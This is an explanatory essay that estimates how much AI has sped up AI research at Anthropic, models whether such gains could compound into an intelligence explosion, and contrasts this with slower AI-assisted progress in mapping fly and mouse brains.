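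The judgement of "about twice as fast" therefore rests partly on METR's reputation. It has some support from Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer but no obvious interest in exaggerating it. The company's safety policy treats a doubling of progress caused by AI as a warning threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

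The result also surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Does twice the progress need ten times the labour?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have more than doubled researchers' speed, because researchers are only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

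Like Greenblatt, Cotra first separates progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger training runs, because speeding up staff does not make training runs larger. If algorithms normally supply two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast for total progress to double, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they supply half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's part in it.

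Cotra then uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal exponents for labour and experiment compute. If compute is unchanged, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Cotra's last adjustment accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Hiring and growth in computing made up for this at the old pace, but the uplift from AI must keep rising to sustain the new one. Since progress had already been fast for several months, Cotra raised the estimate to about 10, while warning that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

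A labour uplift of 10 is an extraordinary claim, since it means everyone at Anthropic gets as much done as if they thought, read, typed and talked ten times faster. In informal Slack polls, where the company's staff voted with emoji, they estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. Cotra finds the two figures surprisingly close. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who say they work 12 times faster may be thinking mainly of the tasks AI does well. In July a METR researcher used the figures on code to estimate a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI improved between July and October, and it helps with more than code, but a rise from 2.5 to 10 or 12 in a few months would be so steep that at least one of the methods is probably far off.

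### How much of the credit belongs to computing power

In the calculation, Cotra assumes that the computing power used for experiments kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this is unlikely. Once AI lets researchers produce many more ideas, each extra chip for testing them becomes more valuable, so a sensible company will shift computing power towards experiments.

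Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If AI multiplies a company's labour by some factor, and the company can buy more compute at the same price per chip, it does best by multiplying experiment compute by the same factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI itself and 36% to the additional compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

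If Tadepalli is right, the labour uplift is also much smaller. Multiplying both labour and compute by 2.5 makes algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, so Anthropic could double its progress with a labour uplift of only 2.5. If compute stayed on its old path and the two inputs had equal exponents, Anthropic would need a labour uplift of more than 6.

The table applies both assumptions to METR's range of estimates. The calculation attributes 80% of each increase to AI and any compute added because of AI, treats a third of normal progress as coming from larger training runs, and weights labour and experiment compute equally. It leaves out Cotra's last adjustment, which would raise every figure.

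| Pace of progress since October 2025, compared with before | Labour uplift if experiment compute kept its old growth | Labour uplift if experiment compute rose in step with labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.9 | 11 | 3.3 |

A tenfold uplift would require the pace to be close to the highest estimate, unless ideas have become much harder to find. The main estimate implies an uplift of about twofold or fourfold, depending on how computing changed.

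Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives and has no figures for how much compute its experiments used. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that METR did not rule out experiment compute. The interviews offer some indirect support, since one researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and testing each idea takes compute.

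The argument's weakest assumption is that each extra chip costs the same. Anthropic has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them away from training and paying customers. If the cost climbs steeply, the company will add less computing, and AI will account for more of the combined effect. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of computing rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. The share could also be that high if Anthropic was slow to move its chips, but only if it had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli doubts that a company so preoccupied with computing would be that slow.

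METR could also defend its 80% as a matter of definition. If Anthropic added computing only because AI had produced more ideas to test, it is reasonable to count both the extra ideas and the extra computing as effects of AI, since Anthropic would have had neither without it. This is the right way to count for someone who wants to know how much faster AI research now goes.

Assuming that computing grows in step with labour is the wrong way to predict what the same tools would do in other fields. The labour uplift in the table's main estimate is 2.1, which makes algorithms improve 2.1 times as fast if computing grows to match. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra computing, the same uplift makes them improve only 1.5 times as fast. Neuroscientists who get the same help from AI but can't quickly get more microscopes and animals are closer to the second case.

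Data on how AI companies divide their chips between experiments, final training runs and serving customers would help settle the dispute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish these figures and the share of research that AI does.

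## Why gains may compound in AI development and not in neuroscience

Anthropic's engineers use Claude to build the next Claude. If the next one is better at research, they can build its successor sooner, and the gains may compound. Neuroscientists use Claude too, but mapping a fly's brain doesn't improve Claude, so they mostly rely on AI developers for better tools. Whether AI research will keep speeding itself up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find and how badly researchers need more chips.

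### The feedback condition

Let S be the quality of AI software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines better software as software that needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability. S doubles when the computing needed falls by half. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage per year, and c sets the starting pace. The exponent λ again measures how much extra parallel effort helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If E never changed, growth would slow as S rose.

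Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the research workforce keeps growing.

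This version leaves out experiments. If effort E instead combines labour and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas formula, with labour's share equal to a and compute held fixed, E rises only as fast as S^a. Growth then speeds up only if aλ is greater than β.

This example assumes, purely for illustration, that λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and the first doubling of S takes six months. If effort rises in step with S, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under three years, and the eleventh takes six weeks. If experiment compute is fixed and a is 0.55, as Greenblatt guesses, then aλ is 0.385 and the condition fails. The thousandfold improvement then takes more than seven years, and the eleventh doubling takes 13 months.

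Even the feedback loop that fails the threshold condition speeds up progress a great deal. With the same β but no growth in effort, the eleventh doubling would take 16 years.

People still do much of the research, so E rises more slowly than S and the condition is harder to meet. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. They think productivity gains are still too small for an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

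### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If effort rises in proportion to S, progress speeds up when r is above 1.

If software efficiency and research inputs have both grown at steady rates, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Steady growth in both implies that the benefit of the extra effort just offset the growing difficulty. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this method as common.

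If research inputs triple every year, as AI companies' computing power does, and software efficiency also triples, r is exactly 1. If efficiency rises sixfold instead, r is about 1.6, because r is the ratio of the logarithms of the two factors. If it rises 2.8-fold, r is about 0.95 and the loop fades. Small differences in estimates of past efficiency growth can therefore lead to opposite forecasts.

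Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But in the summary of their work in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill describe the debate's data and assumptions as "shakier than most people realize" and call for experiments.

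The forecast also changes if experiments need chips. If experiment compute is fixed, progress speeds up only when r is greater than 1/a, which is 1.8 for Greenblatt's value of a. Most of Ho and Whitfill's range for r is below 1.8. The threshold drops if better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, as Davidson argues. The table gives the lowest r at which progress speeds up under different assumptions.

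| Labour's share of effort (a) | Doubling S allows no extra experiments | Doubling S allows 1.4 times as many | Doubling S allows twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

An r of 1.2 to 1.9 is above every threshold in the last column and below the one in the first row of the first column. Most of the other thresholds fall within that range. The comparison also assumes that the estimates of r count staff and computing together. An estimate that counted only staff would be too high, because it would attribute progress from extra chips to staff.

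### How fast algorithms improve

The numerator of the ratio, the growth of software efficiency, is itself hard to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful attempts. It combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It then estimates how much extra computing raises ability by comparing models within families that Meta trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing. It attributes the remaining improvement in other leading models to better algorithms and data.

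Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year. With training compute held fixed, models would still have gained about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 points in total. But two of Meta's model families implied a fourfold or fivefold fall each year, and the third implied a twentyfold fall. The full range ran from no improvement to a factor of 50. They were suspicious of the third family but had no strong reason to leave it out.

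Other estimates are mostly lower. Epoch AI's earlier work found that the computing needed halved every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the figure was about fourfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical post whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, argues that both numbers are misleading. It describes the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) as a huge advance, but estimates that the core learning algorithm has become less than ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. It attributes the rest to better data, longer inputs and many adjustments to new hardware. The author suspects that some estimates count those adjustments twice, as better software and as more computing.

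The post checks this against nanochat, Karpathy's small language model. Nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving comes from multiplying a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimisation and 8 for better data. Without the hardware, the saving is a hundredfold in seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The largest factor is better data, which AI can help to produce, but cleverer algorithms don't automatically lead to it.

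Part of the gap between twofold and sixfold may come from the size of the models. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 training operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The experimenters extrapolated that it would be about 91 times as efficient at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A company that adopted the Transformer and then only bought more chips would therefore appear to be making steady algorithmic progress.

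AI researchers on fixed hardware wouldn't get the part of the gain that comes from using new algorithms with more computing power, so including it overstates the progress they could make. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. But if the company uses the new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, as in 2025, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the bias is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and computing power doesn't grow much in between. Yet if research inputs had tripled over that year, the correction in this example would lower r from 1.1 to 0.83. A bias of that size could mean that r is below 1 even when the estimate is slightly above it.

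Recent evidence from Anthropic points to fast algorithmic progress. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in December that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new records and that Kaplan credits better algorithms.

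*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Loss is a poor substitute for S. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while the rise in its models' ability scores has not sped up nearly as much. Calculating r from loss would therefore give a very different answer from calculating it from ability, and nobody has settled which is the better guide to how well a model does research.

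### Could the AI loop end early?

Sceptics can accept that r is above 1 today and still doubt that the loop will run for long, because neither exponent has to stay constant. As the sceptical post points out, optimisation has hard limits. A company can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit. As software approaches such limits, β rises. With the illustrative values above, a hundredfold improvement makes progress only 2.5 times as fast, and the loop would stop there if no further improvement were possible. Making progress ten times as fast would take a 100,000-fold improvement.

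The other exponent, λ, may fall as E becomes very large. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies employ. Phil Trammell argues in a July report, summarised by Epoch AI, that progress may then depend on how well anyone can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

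Chips may matter most to whether gains compound. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Despite the emphasis on algorithms, Kaplan regards computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli attributes more than a third of Anthropic's recent acceleration to extra compute for experiments, which would not be available if hardware were fixed.

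The strongest reply is that hardware won't stay fixed. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one field helps others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, where growth becomes infinite in the equations. Bottlenecks did not change the result as long as automation advanced fast enough. But the result depends heavily on that condition, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will delay the rest.

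The roughly doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show that gains compound, because a one-off improvement would also produce a single increase in speed. Cotra notes that if the acceleration does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. Ho and colleagues found that the abilities of leading models began to rise 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. That was ten months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code, so coding agents can't have caused it. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. To show compounding, researchers would need to find that the pace keeps rising after accounting for new chips and staff.

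A short feedback loop seems more likely than an endless one, since some limit must apply eventually. Even without explosive progress, AI research would speed up more than neuroscience if it gained more from each improvement in AI.

### The equation for neuroscience

Let N measure how far neuroscientists have come towards brain emulation, for example by the number of neurons they have mapped. The matching equations are

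growth rate of N = d × F^μ × N^(−γ) and F = S^b × M^(1 − b)

F is the research effort in neuroscience, M is the supply of animals, tissue and microscopes, and b is labour's share of the effort. The constants d, μ and γ correspond to c, λ and β. For simplicity, the equations assume that AI does all the labour, which overstates what today's tools can do.

In these equations, better AI software (S) helps neuroscientists get more done, but neuroscience discoveries (N) don't improve AI software. Each discovery only makes the next one harder. If S grows at a constant percentage rate and the number of microscopes (M) stays fixed, N also settles into growing at a constant percentage rate. That rate can rise only if S grows faster or someone buys more microscopes.

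Nobody has published estimates of b, μ or γ for emulation research. For illustration, if b were 0.3 and S rose a thousandfold while M stayed fixed, effort in neuroscience would rise about eightfold. The same rise in S would increase effort in AI research 45-fold if experiment compute stayed fixed and labour's share were 0.55.

Effort in neuroscience may not rise even eightfold, because thought probably replaces experiments less easily there than in the Cobb-Douglas formula. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it could rise at most 1.4-fold, however good the software became. The same elasticity would limit the rise in AI research effort to 2.2-fold, but Davidson expects the elasticity there to be much closer to 1.

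Economists could measure how much a field benefits from AI. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, proposes a framework for quantifying the "marginal returns to intelligence" and for linking AI tests to the opportunities in particular fields. Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect these returns to be low in biology, where advances may need slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world.

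If AI progress became explosive, neuroscience would speed up after it, and AI might eventually build the microscopes too. But the compounding would happen in AI research, and neuroscientists would benefit through the AI tools that research produced.

### Loops inside neuroscience

N can sometimes raise S, because brain research has helped AI designers before. In 1980 the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network that drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, and later image-recognition networks used a similar layered structure. Hubel and Wiesel had published those studies around 1960, about twenty years before Fukushima's design.

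Such findings don't seem to drive AI progress now. The sceptical post's long list of advances since 2018 includes ways to split a model into specialised parts, handle longer inputs, store numbers in fewer bits and produce better training data. None of them depended on a new recording or map of a brain. A detailed map of the cortex might still reveal a learning rule that AI researchers have missed, in which case funding brain research would also hasten AGI. But AI companies have little reason to wait for such a map, because they can test other ideas on their own chips right away.

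Neuroscientists also improve their own tools. A brighter calcium sensor lets them record more neurons, and what they learn may help them design the next sensor. But each turn of this feedback loop takes a long time, because researchers have to make the new protein, test it in living cells and get it into animals. Other laboratories then have to adopt it. An AI company can use an improved model in its next research project almost immediately.

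The delay alone makes a large difference. Suppose each turn of the loop makes the next round of work 20% more productive. Over six years, productivity rises about eightyfold if a turn takes three months, but only 1.7-fold if it takes two years. A new neuroscience instrument also tends to improve only one step of the work. A better sensor, for example, doesn't speed up brain slicing.

Neuron tracing has the feedback loop most like AI's own. People correct the software's mistakes, engineers train a better version on the corrected tracings, and that version leaves fewer mistakes to correct. All of this happens on computers, so each round can be much faster than in the loop for sensors. But the loop still has to start with images of real tissue, and AI companies' method of having models generate their own practice problems works less well when the answers can only come from the brain. Each round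 also removes the easy mistakes first, so the ones that remain may be hard even for people to judge.

Amdahl's law limits the gains from this loop too. If proofreading took half the time of a mapping project, software that eliminated it would only double the project's speed.

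## Tracing neurons in brain images, from the fly to the mouse

In *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), the British research charity Wellcome estimated that correcting a computer-made map of one mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. Two years later, Google researchers described software that might reduce this work about 80-fold. The benefit to the whole project depends on how much the rest of it costs, and on whether the software works as well on a whole brain as it did in its test.

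### From slices to a wiring diagram

The MICrONS consortium cut its cubic millimetre of mouse cortex into more than 25,000 slices, according to BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*. Software first aligns the images of the slices, shifting and stretching each one until its cells line up with those in the next. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, are about 50 nanometres wide, so a small misalignment can make an axon seem to stop or run into its neighbour. Zanichelli and colleagues describe misalignment as a dominant cause of later tracing errors, though the best programs now misalign as few as 0.06% of image pairs.

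Next, a neural network groups the voxels (three-dimensional pixels, here about 10 nanometres across) that belong to the same cell. It is usually set to leave each neuron in many fragments rather than risk joining two cells, because wrongly joined cells are hard to separate later. Another program then selects which fragments to join. A separate network finds the synapses and records which neuron lies on each side of them. In the MICrONS images, software found 523 million synapses.

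People then proofread the result for errors, including splits and merges. In a split, the software has broken one neuron into pieces, so the map is missing some of that neuron's connections. In a merge, the software has joined parts of different neurons, so the map shows connections that don't exist.

Even very rare errors add up, because a millimetre of axon can cross 50,000 slices. If the software had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the axon at each slice, it would trace less than 1% of such axons correctly from end to end, and a person would have to fix the rest. With a 1 in a million chance, it would trace about 95% correctly.

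The biologists who made the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, tried a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory in the 1970s, found it inadequate, and went back to tracing neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined slices from several worms, and the work took about 15 years.

### Recognising a neuron by its shape

In 2018 Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google published the flood-filling network, which works rather like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program. It starts from one voxel inside a neuron and estimates which voxels in a small box around it belong to the same cell. It then moves the box to the edge of the filled region and repeats, using its earlier answers as part of the input. Most earlier programs first marked cell boundaries throughout the image, then grouped the voxels.

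A network that processes one small box at a time can't detect errors such as a second cell body or an implausible U-turn in the axon of the cell it is filling, but a person who looks at the whole shape often can. When researchers mapped about half of a fly's brain in 2020, the proofreaders began by checking each neuron for an odd shape. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes this as "a task still much easier for humans than machines".

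Researchers have since automated part of that judgement. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* presents simple rules for finding merge errors, such as a branch that suddenly changes width or an axon that doubles back towards the cell body. NEURD then cuts off everything beyond the error. This removes false connections but doesn't find the pieces that belong there. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, researchers therefore used NEURD on many of the neurons that receive signals, but had people proofread every neuron whose outgoing connections they were studying.

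Google's PATHFINDER, from May 2025, learns what neurons look like instead of following hand-written rules. It first divides the image into fragments and lists many possible ways to join them. A separate network then scores each join by how much the resulting shape resembles a real neuron. Google trained this network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it had examples of how real axons branch and curve.

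In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues report that their method made about a tenth as many errors in tracing axons as the best earlier method, in a test on every axon in one block of mouse cortex. They estimate that proofreaders of a whole mouse brain could therefore work up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates had assumed.

The 84-fold improvement is relative to a forecast, while the tenfold one is relative to another method. The 84-fold improvement also comes from images of unusually high quality. Zanichelli and colleagues say it could be a "step-change in the economics of connectomics", but only if other researchers can confirm it and get similar results with other microscopes. They also cite a smaller gain from a different set of images, of the mouse hippocampus, where newer imaging and software together made proofreading one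 difficult type of axon about five times as efficient.

Google has since improved PATHFINDER further. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes MoGen, a model trained on 1,795 real mouse axons to generate artificial neuron shapes. Experts could not tell its fragments from real ones. When the team replaced 10% of PATHFINDER's training data with these shapes, tracing errors fell by 4.4%. Artificial data can therefore help, but so far it has improved tracing far less than the original method did with neurons that people had checked.

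Shared tests may also speed up this work. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps, and used them to train a single network to correct both splits and merges. Machine learning researchers who have never worked with brain tissue can now compete on the same problem. Brown, Farkas and colleagues still call proofreading the rate-limiting step in making detailed connectomes.

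### Two maps of the fly

Researchers have now finished two connectomes that cover the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. The FlyWire consortium published the first in 2024. It covers a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that AI from Princeton University did the initial tracing, and that 287 researchers and a number of volunteers then spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading it. (UKRI is the British government's research funding agency.)

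The second map appeared in the journal *Cell* on 3 September 2026. It covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, including the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord), and has about 166,700 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Because the researchers kept the neck intact, they could follow signals from the eyes through the brain to the neurons that control movement. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 29 experts proofread the map over three years, an estimated 44 person-years of work.

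Proofreading time per neuron did not fall between the two maps. Assuming 2,000 hours of work a year, it was about 28 minutes for FlyWire and 32 minutes for the male fly. The male fly's proofreaders aimed for a finished map with every neuron labelled, which may have taken extra time. They had also finished by September 2025, so they must have done most of the work before PATHFINDER appeared.

Proofreaders could probably work faster now. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on proofreaders' past decisions and tested it on the male fly. With the model, one type of proofreading could achieve 90% of the results with 20% of the effort. The model also joined about 200,000 fragments to neurons without human review.

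But proofreading was only part of the project, which took about ten years. If the three years of proofreading had come after everything else, software that did it instantly would have cut the project to seven years, making it about 1.4 times as fast. The real saving would have been smaller, because the team assembled the images in three phases and began proofreading each part as soon as it was ready.

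### A fly map in Minecraft

Two days after the *Cell* paper appeared, Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a simulated fly moving around a glass room in the video game Minecraft. Smith built the simulation from the male fly's map with the help of GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), estimates that a team of professional engineers would once have needed months to build it. Smith called it a first version, still in development, and had not yet released the code.

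To make the fly move, Smith needed more than the map. He or she also needed equations for how each neuron adds up its inputs and when it fires, a way to turn the game's light and walls into signals for the fly's visual neurons, and a way to turn the activity of other neurons into movement. These are mainly programming problems, which language models are good at solving. Smith may also have had more than two days. According to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026), Janelia Research Campus in Virginia and its partners had released version 1.0 of the map in June, nearly three months before the paper.

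Other developers soon connected the map to Doom, a parking task and Bitcoin trading. Popular AI points out that a developer's choice of equations, and of how to connect the map to the task, can largely determine how the finished system behaves. A fly that turns away from a wall may do so because of its real wiring or how the developer translated neural activity into steering. One way to test this is to scramble the wiring and see whether the behaviour gets worse. In an October preprint that Popular AI describes, the real wiring did better than scrambled versions on two artificial tasks, but a study of a different task found no consistent advantage.

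Like every earlier brain model, the Minecraft fly falls short of a faithful emulation, but it shows that AI speeds up some steps of brain research more than others. An AI assistant helped one student build a working simulation in days, using a map that had taken experts 44 person-years just to proofread.

### Why one mouse neuron can take 40 hours

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons puts the time to proofread a fly neuron at 20 to 30 minutes, which agrees well with the totals for the two fly maps. A mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, about 100 times as long.

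Part of the reason is size. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) puts the volume of a fly's brain at 0.0175 cubic millimetres and a mouse's at about 500, which is more than 28,000 times as large. The mouse has only about 500 times as many neurons, so its brain has about 57 times as much tissue per neuron. Mouse neurons have longer and more numerous branches, and the software can make a tracing error on every extra stretch of axon. Missing or damaged slices add to the work, because a person has to decide which fragments on either side of the gap belong together.

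The 40-hour figure is for pyramidal cells in the cortex, which are among the hardest neurons to trace, and it usually covers only their nearby branches. At $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders, the labour costs about $400 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a company might charge a laboratory $500 to $1,000 for the work.

By September 2024, proofreaders had made more than a million corrections to the MICrONS map, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. But a year later they had fully proofread only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons. Scientists corrected the cells they needed for their own studies, so some neurons are far more complete than others. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading all the neurons in this one five-hundredth of a mouse brain would take about 2,000 person-years.

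The cost of mapping small brains, adjusted for inflation, has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent maps. It fell 165-fold in roughly 40 years, halving about every five years. If the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, AI developers get a 165-fold improvement in less than three years. With a twofold annual gain, which is closer to the sceptical estimate, the same improvement takes about seven and a half years. The comparison is rough, since the cost figures come from different animals and the cost of mapping a neuron depends heavily on its size.

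At $1,000 per neuron, proofreading alone would cost $70 billion for the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Schons calculates that the cost of the whole process has to fall to about $10 per neuron to map a mouse brain for roughly $1 billion. Mapping a human brain for the same total would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

### The price of a whole mouse brain

Wellcome's estimate for the mouse was lower than $70 billion, perhaps because most of a mouse's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that don't need 40 hours each. Wellcome estimated $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, so proofreading made up at least 97% of the combined cost.

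An 80-fold reduction would cut the cost of proofreading to between $88 million and $263 million. Imaging would cost as much as before, so the total would fall from $7.2–21.3 billion to about $290–560 million, and imaging would make up more than half of the new total. The map would become 25 to 38 times cheaper, with the unchanged cost of imaging limiting the savings in the same way that Amdahl's law limits savings in time.

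The figures leave out the cost of computing. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, adapted Wellcome's estimate to include $800 million over two years for aligning the images and doing the first automatic tracing. With that included, an 80-fold cut in proofreading makes the whole map only 7 to 16 times cheaper, and computing becomes the largest expense. Better algorithms and cheaper chips may well have lowered the computing cost since 2023.

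The 80-fold cut may also be too generous when applied to Wellcome's estimate. According to Schons, PATHFINDER allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. Dividing that by 84 gives a rate of 800 for the older methods. If these are hours of human work, a whole mouse brain would have taken about 310,000 person-years at the old rate, three times Wellcome's figure, and would take about 3,700 at the new one.

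*MoGen* (Rieger et al., 2026) estimates that its 4.4% reduction in errors would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the total with PATHFINDER would be about 3,600 person-years. This is close to the 3,700 from Schons's figure, although both probably rest on the same Google data. Either total would be a roughly 27-fold reduction from Wellcome's 100,000 person-years.

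The table gives the cost of a map of the whole mouse brain under each assumption. It pairs Wellcome's lower figures together, and likewise its higher figures.

| Proofreading needed | Imaging and proofreading | Times cheaper | With $800 million for computing | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's estimate | $7.2–21.3 billion | – | $8.0–22.1 billion | – |
| 27 times less | $0.46–1.1 billion | 16–20 | $1.3–1.9 billion | 6–12 |
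| 80 times less | $0.29–0.56 billion | 25–38 | $1.1–1.4 billion | 7–16 |
| None | $0.2–0.3 billion | 36–71 | $1.0–1.1 billion | 8–20 |

If computing still costs as much as E11 Bio assumed, perfect software would save little more than the 27-fold cut already does on paper. Another large reduction in cost would have to come from imaging or computing.

The project's duration would shrink much less than its cost. E11 Bio's breakdown allows five years for imaging, two for computing and 7 to 15 for proofreading. If those stages followed one another, the map would take 14 to 22 years. Without proofreading it would take seven years, which is only two to three times as fast.

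Even so, the drop in cost could matter more to the field than the time saved on one map. Few funders would pay $10 billion for a mouse connectome, but several might consider $500 million. Measuring how much faster AI makes each task misses the benefit of completing a project that would otherwise never have started.

### Software, microscopes and chemistry

Much of the progress in connectomics came from outside machine learning. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) credit the advances of the past two decades to both imaging and computer science, and argue that AI will drive much of the field's future progress.

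The FlyWire images offer one of the few ways to isolate the effect of software, because researchers took them years before the consortium finished its map. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for early manual tracing, a figure from the 2018 paper that introduced the images. FlyWire's proofreaders needed about 28 minutes per neuron. If the hand-traced neurons were typical, automatic tracing reduced the labour about 24-fold on the same images.

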